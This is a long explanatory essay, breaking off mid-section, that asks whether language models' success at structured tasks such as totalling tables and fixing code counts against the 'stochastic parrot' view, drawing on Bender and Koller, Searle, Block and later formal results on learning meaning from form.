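# Does the usefulness of AI for structured tasks count against the view that language models are parrots?

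## What the parrot claim says and what structured tasks are

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The public first knew them for writing fluent prose, but people now also use them for structured tasks, such as totalling columns, querying databases, repairing software and carrying out jobs with many steps. In 2021, before most of this use existed, four researchers called language models "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, and the phrase describes a system that strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean.

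Some people who rely on language models take the models' usefulness as proof that they aren't parrots. Others reply that a thing can be useful without understanding anything. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "parrot" to make several different claims, which depend on different evidence.

### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a few digits or a comma. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The people who run the system can have the software pick the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The random draw makes the output stochastic.

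The probabilities come first from pre-training. Developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of general-purpose AI. At each position in a text, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p = 0.5 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the average penalty. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation of how language continues in a given context, not a table of ready-made completions.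 After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

After pre-training alone, a network only continues text, and on the web the likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and they use people's ratings of its answers to favour the kind people prefer. For mathematics and code, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to answers that passed. This training rewards passing the check rather than predicting the next token of human-written text. The model still produces one token at a time, so "it only predicts the next word" is a fair description of how it produces output, but an outdated description of what training rewards.

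Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. This breaks a problem into smaller pieces and uses extra computation when the model answers.

The last ingredient is the use of tools outside the network, such as a search engine or a code interpreter (a program that runs code). The model emits text in an agreed format, which the surrounding software, known as the harness or scaffolding, treats as a request. That software runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access, content filters and other components. Lin makes the same distinction and adds that every call to the model inside such a loop is still next-token prediction. When a system gets a sum right,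 it may be partly because the model called an ordinary program designed to add correctly.

### The 2021 paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, before any assistant of this kind was on the market. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru were joint first authors, with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They presented the paper in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

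"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" is mainly about size. Its table of models runs from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and 16 gigabytes of text, to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. Bender and her coauthors warned that training at this scale harms the environment and is expensive, and that both burdens fall hardest on the people least likely to benefit. They argued that datasets had become too large to document, and that text collected indiscriminately from the internet overrepresents dominant views and carries prejudices into the models. They also thought researchers were putting too much effort into beating language tests with ever larger models.

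"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot late, in a passage on why people find machine text coherent. It argues that readers make sense of any text in a language they know by imagining someone behind it with beliefs and intentions, even when there is no such person. The example is a set of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, mostly generated by GPT-3, then the best-known text generator, in a confident encyclopaedic style. The paper concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how these forms combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

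In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that she and her coauthors had felt unsure about this part of the paper. In late 2020, most language models ranked candidate sentences inside larger transcription or translation systems rather than writing text for people to read. Even so, by the time the interview appeared, the paper had more than 8,000 citations, and the American Dialect Society had made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

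### Three claims under one phrase

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Several concern belief, agency or responsibility: that a model with fixed weights cannot revise its beliefs, that it has no goals of its own, that it cannot answer for what it asserts. Having a model add up a table doesn't test any of these. Three claims matter for structured tasks.

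The copying claim is that models repeat text they were trained on. It is the hardest version to defend, and the people who coined "stochastic parrots" don't defend it. Bender explained in the interview that the phrase includes "stochastic" because the parroting is not verbatim. Mitchell likewise wrote in a 2026 blog post, quoted by a commenter under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, that developers do not design language models to play text back word for word. Copying does happen, though, and Lin notes that models can reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages, while most output recombines patterns from many sources.

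In principle, one can test whether a model is copying by searching its training data for the output, or by asking a question whose answer cannot be in that data. But developers disclose little about how they build the most advanced models, so outsiders often cannot rule out contamination, meaning the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

The surface-pattern claim is that a model's behaviour comes from which words and symbols tend to occur together, not from any more abstract rule. Such a model could write sentences that nobody has written before and still fail as soon as the familiar pattern no longer led to the right answer. Bender and colleagues cited experiments of this sort as evidence, in which researchers altered language tests to remove "spurious cues", features of a question that go with the right answer without being a reason for it. If most of the true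 statements in a test happened to contain the word "not", for example, a model could score well by relying on that word alone.

How much this claim excludes depends on what counts as a surface pattern. On the narrowest reading, a language model is a large n-gram model, an older technique that predicts each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* lists this reading first and rejects it. A commenter there objected that the 2021 authors never held it, and their paper supports the objection, since it contrasts n-gram models with newer networks that take in far longer stretches of text. On the broader reading, which is the one worth testing, the patterns may be long and intricate but remain tied to wording, position and format, so performance should drop when these change and the underlying problem stays the same. Researchers can test this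 by measuring robustness, which is how well performance holds up under such changes. They can also look inside the network for a mechanism that matches a rule.

The no-meaning claim is that a model trained only on text cannot link words to anything outside language, however well it performs. It goes back to a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller, whose definitions Bender (2024) repeated in slides for a talk. They define form as marks on a page, pixels, bytes or movements of the speech organs, and meaning as a relationship between such forms and something outside language. Philosophers call this kind of link grounding. Training text contains only form, so on this view no amount of it can supply the link.

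A test score cannot settle whether the parrot claim is true, because "however well it performs" is part of the claim. An argument about what meaning requires could bear on it, as could a fact about training. For example, images, human ratings or the results of executed code may give a model something that plain text does not. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, considers a model with access to live train times and thinks this access changes little, because the state of the train reaches the model as more text.

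*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* makes the surface-pattern claim and the no-meaning claim in the same paragraph, supporting the first with experiments and the second with theory. Better scores on tests without spurious cues would therefore weaken the experimental support but not affect the theoretical argument.

The 2021 definition describes a language model, and in her 2026 post Mitchell exempted wider "AI systems" from it. A model with a code interpreter is such a system, so the correct totals it produces are only indirect evidence about the model. The 2021 paper had already discussed larger systems in a footnote, which said that software that steers a model towards a topic or style does not give it communicative intent. The footnote's proposed test for such intent was whether the system, or the organisation behind it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

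### Why structured tasks look like a good test

A structured task is work on material with an explicit form, such as a table, a database, a piece of code or a fixed sequence of steps, and its results can mostly be checked. Finding every customer who ordered twice in March is a structured task, unlike writing a letter of condolence.

Such tasks are useful as evidence partly because a program can check the answers. The 2021 argument is largely that fluent text gives readers misleading impressions, but whether a total is correct doesn't depend on a reader's impression. New inputs are also easy to generate. A table of four amounts, each a whole number from 1 to 999, can be filled in almost a trillion ways, so a randomly filled table is unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data.

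The same properties make structured tasks good training material. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires a program that can check answers, and such programs exist for mathematics and code. High scores on checkable work partly reflect where developers put their effort, and they are a poor guide to how the same model performs on work that no program can check.

### One table, four routes to the answer

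Suppose a user gives a model this table and asks, "What is the total for the North region?"

| Region | Month | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| North | January | 120 |
| South | January | 150 |
| North | February | 80 |
| South | February | 200 |

The correct answer is 120 + 80 = 200, and a system could arrive at it in at least four ways. If the table comes from a spreadsheet tutorial in the training data, the model could reproduce the tutorial's answer. It could also follow a surface cue and give the last number, which happens to be 200. Many real tables end with a total, so a model that answered "total" questions this way would often have been right in training. A third way is to apply a general procedure, which gives the right result for any input of the kind, including inputs never seen before. Here, the procedure is to select the rows marked North and add their amounts. Finally, the model could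 write a short program that does the selecting and adding, and leave the harness to run it.

Nobody could tell which of these routes was used from the answer 200 alone, but small changes to the table can reveal it. Each column in the comparison below changes only one thing about the original table.

| Route | Original | North, January becomes 135 | North, February row moves to the bottom | "North" in the February row becomes "north" |
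|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 200 | 215 | 200 | 200 |
| Recall of a known table | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Last number | 200 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| General procedure | 200 | 215 | 200 | 200 |
| Code that matches "North" exactly | 200 | 215 | 200 | 120 |

Changing a North amount can reveal recall, because a model repeating a remembered answer will still give 200, provided the altered table resembles the known one closely enough to trigger that answer. The habit of giving the last number also still produces 200, so this test can't distinguish it from recall. Moving a row can, because recall still gives 200 while the habit gives 80. Writing "north" in lower case can reveal the use of code, but only careless code, since code written for untidy data will ignore capitals. Reading the harness's log, or switching the interpreter off and asking again, is a more reliable way to detect code.

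The number 200 is also the largest in the table, so a model that always gave the largest number would pass every column except the one with 135. Raising South's January sales to 300 would break that cue, but another would still fit, and no short list of changes rules out every such cue. A tester can instead generate hundreds of random tables, with different numbers of rows in shuffled order. A cue that still worked would have to match the sum every time, and it would then be hard to say how following the cue differs from adding.

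When a model answers by writing code, the interpreter does the arithmetic and the model turns the question into a program. For this table, the program is a single line that filters and sums, and many tutorials contain similar lines. A model could copy one and still get the correct total for a table nobody has seen before, so new numbers in the table don't test whether it copied the program. An unusual request would test that, because there would be no stock line to copy.

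Wrong answers need as much care as right ones. Linguists separate competence, what a system is able to do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given occasion under given conditions. Let the table grow to 4,000 rows, half of them North, and take away the interpreter. Suppose the model selects the right rows and gets each addition right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of a correct total after about 2,000 additions is 0.999 to the power 2,000, or roughly 14%. An observer would see a system that nearly always fails at sums, although it follows the right method throughout. A harness that cut the file off after 1,000 rows would spoil the answer as well, with nothing wrong in the model. Meanwhile the last-number habit scores 100% on tables that end with the requested total, and involves no competence at adding whatever. (Lin uses "competence" for the tasks a system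 can reliably perform, and sets it against agency, which is a different contrast.)

Suppose a model still gets the total right with fresh amounts, shuffled rows and odd spellings, and without an interpreter. That would be strong evidence against the copying and surface-pattern claims for this task, but it would hardly test the no-meaning claim. The task never requires linking the word "North" to a place where people buy things, so replacing "North" with "Blue" in both the table and the question leaves the total at 200.

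## The view that usefulness leaves the parrot claim standing

Some critics draw a general lesson from the example of the region renamed Blue. They argue that if a model can do the whole job with symbols alone, doing it well is no evidence of understanding. This position is older than today's assistants. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) accepted that models such as BERT learn something "very useful in applications". They said that what these models learn is a reflection of meaning in linguistic form, but not meaning itself.

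### Meaning as a link, and an octopus without one

Bender and Koller's argument starts by defining meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which speakers can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. The intent concerns something outside language, such as a window in the case of "Open the window!" It can also concern something that isn't physical, such as a bank account or a computer file system.

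Words alone often don't show what a speaker intends. In "Never ask two China trips to the same party", a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. A listener works this out by combining the conventional meaning of the words, which stays constant across occasions, with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker.

Bender and Koller conclude that a network that learns only by predicting text can't learn to pair expressions with communicative intents, because it sees only the expressions. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad: someone who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. They also cite evidence that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learn words from adults who are attending to the same object as they are. These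 findings are good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a learner with quite different strengths and far more text than any child hears.

The best-known part of the paper is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

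The octopus handles small talk without trouble. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it couldn't build the device, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller say that A had been supplying the meaning of the octopus's messages. The same idea is behind the 2021 passage on parrots.

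The octopus fails in this story. Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail any "sufficiently sensitive test", so they thought the missing link would eventually show in its behaviour. The no-meaning claim is stronger because it is supposed to hold however well the system performs. Two older philosophical arguments support this claim more directly.

### Right answers without understanding

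In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese alone in a room with a set of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rules to match the shapes that come in with shapes to send out, and the rules are so good that the answers look like a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, whatever answers it produces.

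The most common objection is that the person is only one part, and that the whole system of person, books and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the books and work outdoors, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the computer into a robot with cameras. Searle answered that the cameras would only deliver more symbols. Salvaggio similarly says that live train times reach a language model as more text. Both of Searle's replies rest on the intuition that someone following such rules wouldn't understand Chinese, and people who don't share it have little reason to accept his conclusion.

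In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a different machine, which converses only by looking up replies. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass any typed test of that length. The list would be impossibly large, but Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

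A structured version would be a machine that stored the total for every possible table of four amounts from 1 to 999. It would need almost a trillion entries, and it would always give the right total without adding anything.

Searle and Block both deny that right answers prove understanding, but their arguments support different parrot claims. Block's machine copies its answers from a lookup table, so to judge whether a system is like it, we have to find out how the system gets its answers. If a language model turned out to contain a general procedure for addition, the comparison would no longer apply to its sums. Searle's argument would be unaffected, since his rule books may contain any procedure, including a correct one for addition. Evidence about mechanism can therefore refute the copying claim, and perhaps the surface-pattern claim, but a follower of Searle could still deny that the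 model understands anything.

### Failed predictions, and a claim that makes none

Bender and Koller tried to predict what models would get wrong. In an appendix, they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019. One of its five completions advised placing the sticks over one's head. They thought the advice was useless because GPT-2 did not know what the words meant. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

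The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI in May 2020, tested GPT-3, which was a pure language model in this sense. When the prompt included some solved examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions.

One step in the 2020 argument may explain the mistake. Bender and Koller inferred that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep having new things to say. Block's machine would have to do this, but a learner that finds a general procedure would not. For example, the short rule for carrying digits covers infinitely many sums.

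Machine translation gave Bender and Koller more difficulty. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without translated pairs. Bender and Koller admitted that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that such a result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

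That reading is consistent, and Searle would have approved of it. But if every success shows only that the task never needed understanding, no performance can count against the parrot claim, and no one can use it to predict what a model will get wrong. It wouldn't help an accountant judge whether a model can reconcile two ledgers. Failures can't support the claim either. Bad advice about bears is poor evidence that GPT-2 didn't know the meaning of "bear" if good advice would not have shown that it did.

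Other researchers at the time treated performance as evidence that could count for or against the parrot claim. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Philosophy of understanding*, part of a long Stanford report on large general-purpose models, wrote that the best models of the day lapsed into incoherence that suggested they were "merely" stochastic parrots. They asked whether these lapses were inherent or would go away. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could never understand language, and thought scepticism about future ones "may be premature".

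Critics don't always distinguish the two versions of the claim. In a lecture in November 2024, as reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is a claim about performance, and structured tasks can refute it. A program that guessed the total of four random amounts from 1 to 999 would almost never be right, so a model that usually gets such totals right isn't guessing. Bender may have meant that the model produces likely wording without aiming at truth, so a correct answer is a fortunate side effect. On that reading, a model could be correct 99 times in 100 "by chance", but the comparison with a Magic 8 ball is misleading because the toy can't approach that accuracy.

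### Learning what code does from code alone

The example in *Climbing towards NLU* most relevant to structured tasks is a model trained on all the well-formed code in Java, a programming language, on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model sees only the code, without a compiler to translate it into instructions a machine can run, and without sample inputs and outputs. The model is then asked what a given program will print. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and unfair, and say that the unfairness is their point. What a program does when it runs is missing from the training data, just as the islands are missing from the octopus's messages.

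Performance counts for more here than it did with the octopus, because Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They do so because the situation and speaker have little effect on what a program means. Getting from e to i then means working out what the program returns. A model that could reliably do this for new programs, without an interpreter to run them, would understand Java by their definition. A follower of Searle could still object, but Bender and Koller would have to change their definition to do so.

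They also saw a problem with the example. Much code on GitHub comes with unit tests, short programs that check whether another program returns the expected result for a given input. They accepted that a learner could in principle work out from these tests what Java code does, but argued that a human developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests, and that the tests amount to partial grounding.

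Developers have since gone much further than leaving tests in the training text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model doesn't have to recognise a test as a test, because the result of running its code changes the weights directly. The Java example excluded this kind of information, so it no longer describes the models people use for programming. Nobody can therefore cite the 2020 argument as proof that a current model can't know what code does. This doesn't refute the argument, which was about training on form alone and allowed that a model might learn meaning from richer data.

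Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, make a similar observation about human ratings, which give a model some information about whether its answers succeeded as communication. They think Bender and Koller's scepticism has proved partly right, because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyses mathematically how much a model could learn about code without such help. The analysis starts from assertions, which are lines of code stating that two expressions have the same value, as in `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers write assertions that they expect to hold, so the text of code contains indirect evidence about values. To make the learner's position as favourable as possible, Merrill and colleagues let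 it query, without limit, whether two expressions have equal values in a given context, and it always gets a true answer.

They proved that this is enough when every expression has one fixed value wherever it occurs, as in a language of whole-number sums. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the given expression, and records the position of the first that does. The search might stop at "8" for both 2+6 and 5+3, but it would stop at a different string for 2+7. The recorded position is therefore the same for two expressions exactly when their values are equal.

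This makes GPT-3's success at addition less surprising, since a correct sum in a book works much like an assertion. The proof shows only that the information is sufficient for an ideal learner with unlimited time, not that any actual network learns this way. The learner also finds out which expressions are equal without encountering anything they describe, such as eight apples. Merrill and colleagues count a representation that preserves such relations as understanding. This is a weaker requirement than Bender and Koller's, which is a link to something outside language.

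The learner goes wrong when the value of an expression depends on its context, as a variable's value does. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages resembling the programming language Python, in which the symbol M stands for a different number in each language and may be infinite. Programs can test whether a written number n is smaller than M. Suppose the learner has tried every n up to 1,000,000 and the answer was always yes. M might be infinite, or it might be 1,000,001, in which case the next test would give no. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and wherever it stops, there will be two languages it can't tell apart, so it will treat them alike and be wrong about one of them.

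This limit is real but narrow, because the theorem rules out only a single mechanical method that is exactly right for every language in the family. That includes any method a person could carry out with pencil and paper. A working programmer would look up where the file sets M. So the result doesn't imply that language models will have trouble with ordinary variables, but it does show that having the tests in the text doesn't by itself prove that text is enough. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect its added complexity to make the problem harder, if anything.

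File systems and databases also complicate the view. They lie outside language by Bender and Koller's definition, and an agent that sends a command to rename a file changes something there and receives the result. If its training included many such exchanges, it has had some of the data that the octopus lacked. A defender of the view could still give Searle's answer about the robot, since the result arrives as symbols. But that answer would apply to any digital system, whatever its sensors, and it makes the content of the training data irrelevant, when the argument about the octopus and Java depended entirely on that content.

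### What the wording of a request leaves out

Adding a column of numbers is a much simpler case than running code. The task requires no link to the world, so getting every total right would not be evidence that a model has one, and lacking one is no reason to expect wrong totals.

The link could matter earlier, when someone has to decide which numbers to add. Cheng and Cotterell supply a way to measure this. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends (in their notation M is a variable, no longer a set of pairs), U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else, including the earlier conversation. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about meaning that remains after reading the utterance alone splits into two parts:

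H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The term H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that would remain even for a listener who knew the context, and I(M; C | U) is what only the context can resolve. They prove that when there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

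Suppose a manager asks for "total sales for North". The firm sometimes counts sales before refunds and sometimes after, and its year may be the calendar year or the tax year, so the request has four readings. Suppose also that they are equally likely given the wording, but every colleague knows which one the manager means. Then H(M | U) is 2 bits, and the context would resolve both. With p = 0.25, H₂(p) is about 0.81 and log 3 is about 1.58, so the right-hand side is 1 − 1.19/1.58, or 0.25. A system that sees only the request has at most a one in four chance of choosing the right reading, even if its arithmetic is flawless.

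No amount of training on text or anything else can raise this ceiling, because the missing information isn't in the request. But the same ceiling applies to a new employee who finds the request on a slip of paper, since the theorem limits what anyone, human or machine, can get out of a message without context. An assistant that can read the earlier conversation, the firm's accounting rules and last year's report has much of that context. The wording of a well-specified structured task settles nearly everything, so the ceiling hardly restricts performance. This is one reason such tasks suit language models, and why success at them is weak evidence about performance on looser requests.

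### The critics of 2026

Bender (2026) still defends the parrot description and grants language models very little usefulness. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, she compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. She accepts that the new systems are more complex, but holds that at a fundamental level they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". She calls their apparent mind a parlour trick, and says it persuades people despite a lack of evidence that the systems are reliable.

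Bender offers little evidence about reliability on structured tasks. She relies mainly on a 2022 survey by Deborah Raji and colleagues of documented failures in many kinds of AI systems, published before ChatGPT was released. She makes a better objection in a footnote, where she argues that claims about what a model can do extrapolate from its scores on finite sets of test questions, and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its correct outputs. This is a fair warning against concluding that a model can reason because it scores well on reasoning problems. It has less force against a modest claim, such as that a model correctly totals randomly generated tables. Testing the model on more random tables can support that claim without a theory, much as trials can show that a drug works before anyone knows how.

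Elsewhere in the article, Bender comes close to dividing work between software and people. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would make decisions on public contracts. Bender says that either these decisions are fully mechanical, in which case software can make them, or, far more likely, they require judgement that elected officials are avoiding. Much of what people now ask language models to do with tables is mechanical in this sense.

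In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Nanna Inie (2026) also recommend describing systems by what people build them for or do with them, and dropping metaphors of cognition. By this rule, one can say that a firm uses a model to match invoices, but not that the model understands invoices. The rule keeps a description of usefulness from turning into a claim about minds, but it doesn't settle whether such a claim would be true.

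The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio concedes far more in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), where he accepts that agents handle complex tasks efficiently and can rewrite code until it works. He warns fellow critics against sharing amusing errors as if they were typical of what users see, and points out that a system that did nothing useful would not threaten anyone's job. He still says of the parrot description that "the frame holds." He describes an agent as a flock of parrots whose outputs feed into one another, and says that readers who once imagined intent behind text now imagine it behind code.

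He says little in defence of that description and concentrates on accountability and cost. He argues that nobody can hold the software responsible when it wrongly denies a retiree benefits, that agents run in loops and use far more computing power than a purpose-built program, and that people produce software faster than anyone can review it. One of his examples is a household budget calculator with a fixed value written into its code. It works for the single man who had it made but leads to overdraft fees when a single mother uses it.

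The calculator's arithmetic may be perfect and the program may pass every test yet still have a fault, because the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Human programmers make the same mistake, so it doesn't show that a parrot wrote the program. The lack of accountability doesn't establish the parrot claim either. A spreadsheet can't be held accountable for its results, and a system that understood every word might still lack the legal or social standing to be. Salvaggio's objections could all be right even if the no-meaning claim were false, which makes them stronger as criticism of the industry but of little use in deciding what language models are.

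Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject both the critics who use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss the systems and those who soften their criticism as the systems improve. In their view the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They argue that people who hand over work give up the slow, grounded activity that thinking consists of, and that the systems displace other people from their jobs. They stress that much of the displaced work is traditionally done by women. They want to keep the phrase and use it with mechanical precision, to specify what people lose when they delegate.

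The point about delegation is sound, but it doesn't depend on the model being a parrot. A student who gets a friend to do the statistics homework learns no statistics, even if the friend understands it well. But when Ray and Guest write that "statistical pattern-matching" takes the place of thinking, they make a claim about what happens inside the system. That claim could be false for some tasks, such as sums, if the model actually adds by a general procedure.

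## The view that usefulness refutes the parrot claim

Many people who work with language models every day think the results are enough to refute the parrot claim. The journalist Kelsey Piper gives a typical example in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). While she was writing the article, Claude was changing the code of a video game for her and had already added about three dozen minor characters. When the game crashed, she told Claude there was a screenshot of the error on her desktop. Claude found it, identified the problem and fixed the code. Piper sees no reason ever to hear the words "stochastic parrot" again. In her experience, socialists mostly dismiss AI as hype, except those who analyse data for a living.

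### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the argument from usefulness goes like this:

1. People give models private tables and new codebases. This touches none of the three parrot claims yet, but it sets up a test of the copying claim.
2. The right output for such material is in no training text. If so, a model that only copied would fail.
3. Models often produce the right output anyway. Together with the first two steps, this contradicts the copying claim.
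4. The best explanation is that the model represents what the table or program contains and works from that. This step is aimed at the surface-pattern claim.
5. Understanding a table or program consists in being able to do such things. Only this premise reaches the no-meaning claim.

Defenders often go straight from the third step to the conclusion, although most of the disagreement is about the last two.

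### More tables than any store could hold

The second step is to count the possible tables. The four-amount table has almost a trillion possible contents, which isn't quite enough to rule out storage. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, gives the size of the model's training set as about 12.5 trillion tokens. But a table of eight amounts from 1 to 999 has 999⁸ possible contents, or about 10²⁴. Even if each of those training tokens had been a different complete table with its total, the training set would have covered only one possible table in 80 billion.

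The network could not store the answers either. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the largest models with downloadable weights have up to 2.4 trillion parameters, or about 4 × 10¹³ bits at 16 bits each. Storing a single bit for each eight-amount table would take about 26 billion networks of that size. Always guessing the most likely total, 4,000, would be right only about once in 2,000 tables.

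In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque used addition to argue against Searle's Chinese room. He imagined a person who can't add, in a room with a book that gives the total of every possible list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, which is more than the usual estimates, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A partial book wouldn't help, because one with 10²⁰ entries, about the limit of storage when he wrote, would contain a randomly chosen list with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

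The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made a similar calculation for machines that converse from memory, like Block's. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) reports that, because of physical limits on storage and communication, such a machine could pass a conversation test of at most a few seconds. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which was about what is possible in principle, but a physically impossible machine can't explain what an actual model does with a spreadsheet.

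Programs are harder to count than tables, and the second step is less secure for them. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in 12 public Python projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the best score had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores that February, explaining in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

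That is a good reason to distrust arguments from public test scores, but it doesn't apply to the argument from private code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* includes 276 tasks from startups' private code for this reason. The benchmark's problems are also longer, averaging 107 lines of code across four files. A model that solves one of the private tasks can hardly have copied the whole repair.

The model could still have copied pieces, such as a stock loop or a standard way of opening a file. But that wouldn't explain how it picks the right pieces and fits them to a program it has never encountered. Someone who says it relies on which pieces usually go together has replaced the copying claim with the surface-pattern claim.

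### How often is "often"?

The third step depends on how often models get the answer right, and their usefulness is a poor guide to that. Suppose a job takes a person d minutes, checking the model's attempt takes c minutes, and the check catches every mistake. If the model is right with probability p and the person redoes the failures by hand, the average time with the model is c + (1 − p)d. This is less than d whenever

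p > c/d

If a job takes 20 minutes to do by hand and two minutes to check, the model saves time if it is right more than 10% of the time, so even a model that failed four times out of five would be worth using. If checking takes 19 minutes, the model has to be right more than 95% of the time. For someone who can't check the output at all, such as a clerk sending out a payroll, 99% may not be good enough.

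Piper could easily check the result by playing the game. A reader who commented under her article had no such easy check after asking a Claude model to add a major feature to a project. The reader caught several bugs, then spent so long looking for subtler ones that using the model saved no time. The commenter suspected that Claude does well on small, familiar jobs that nobody will have to maintain.

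Both of them may be describing the same system accurately. "I find it useful" is partly about the user's job, and it counts as evidence about the model only when paired with a measured success rate.

But the success rate needn't be high to refute the copying claim. A model that totalled one in five of the eight-amount tables correctly, without an interpreter, would be right about 400 times as often as the best fixed guess. So the copying claim fails even if the enthusiasts exaggerate. Errors matter more for the fourth step, because their pattern is a clue to how the model gets its answers.

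### From right answers to a representation

A model represents a table if something inside the model varies with the table's contents (it differs, for example, when North's February sales are 90 instead of 80) and the model's answer depends on it. The argument that the model represents the table is that no other explanation remains, since the model isn't guessing and can't be looking the answer up.

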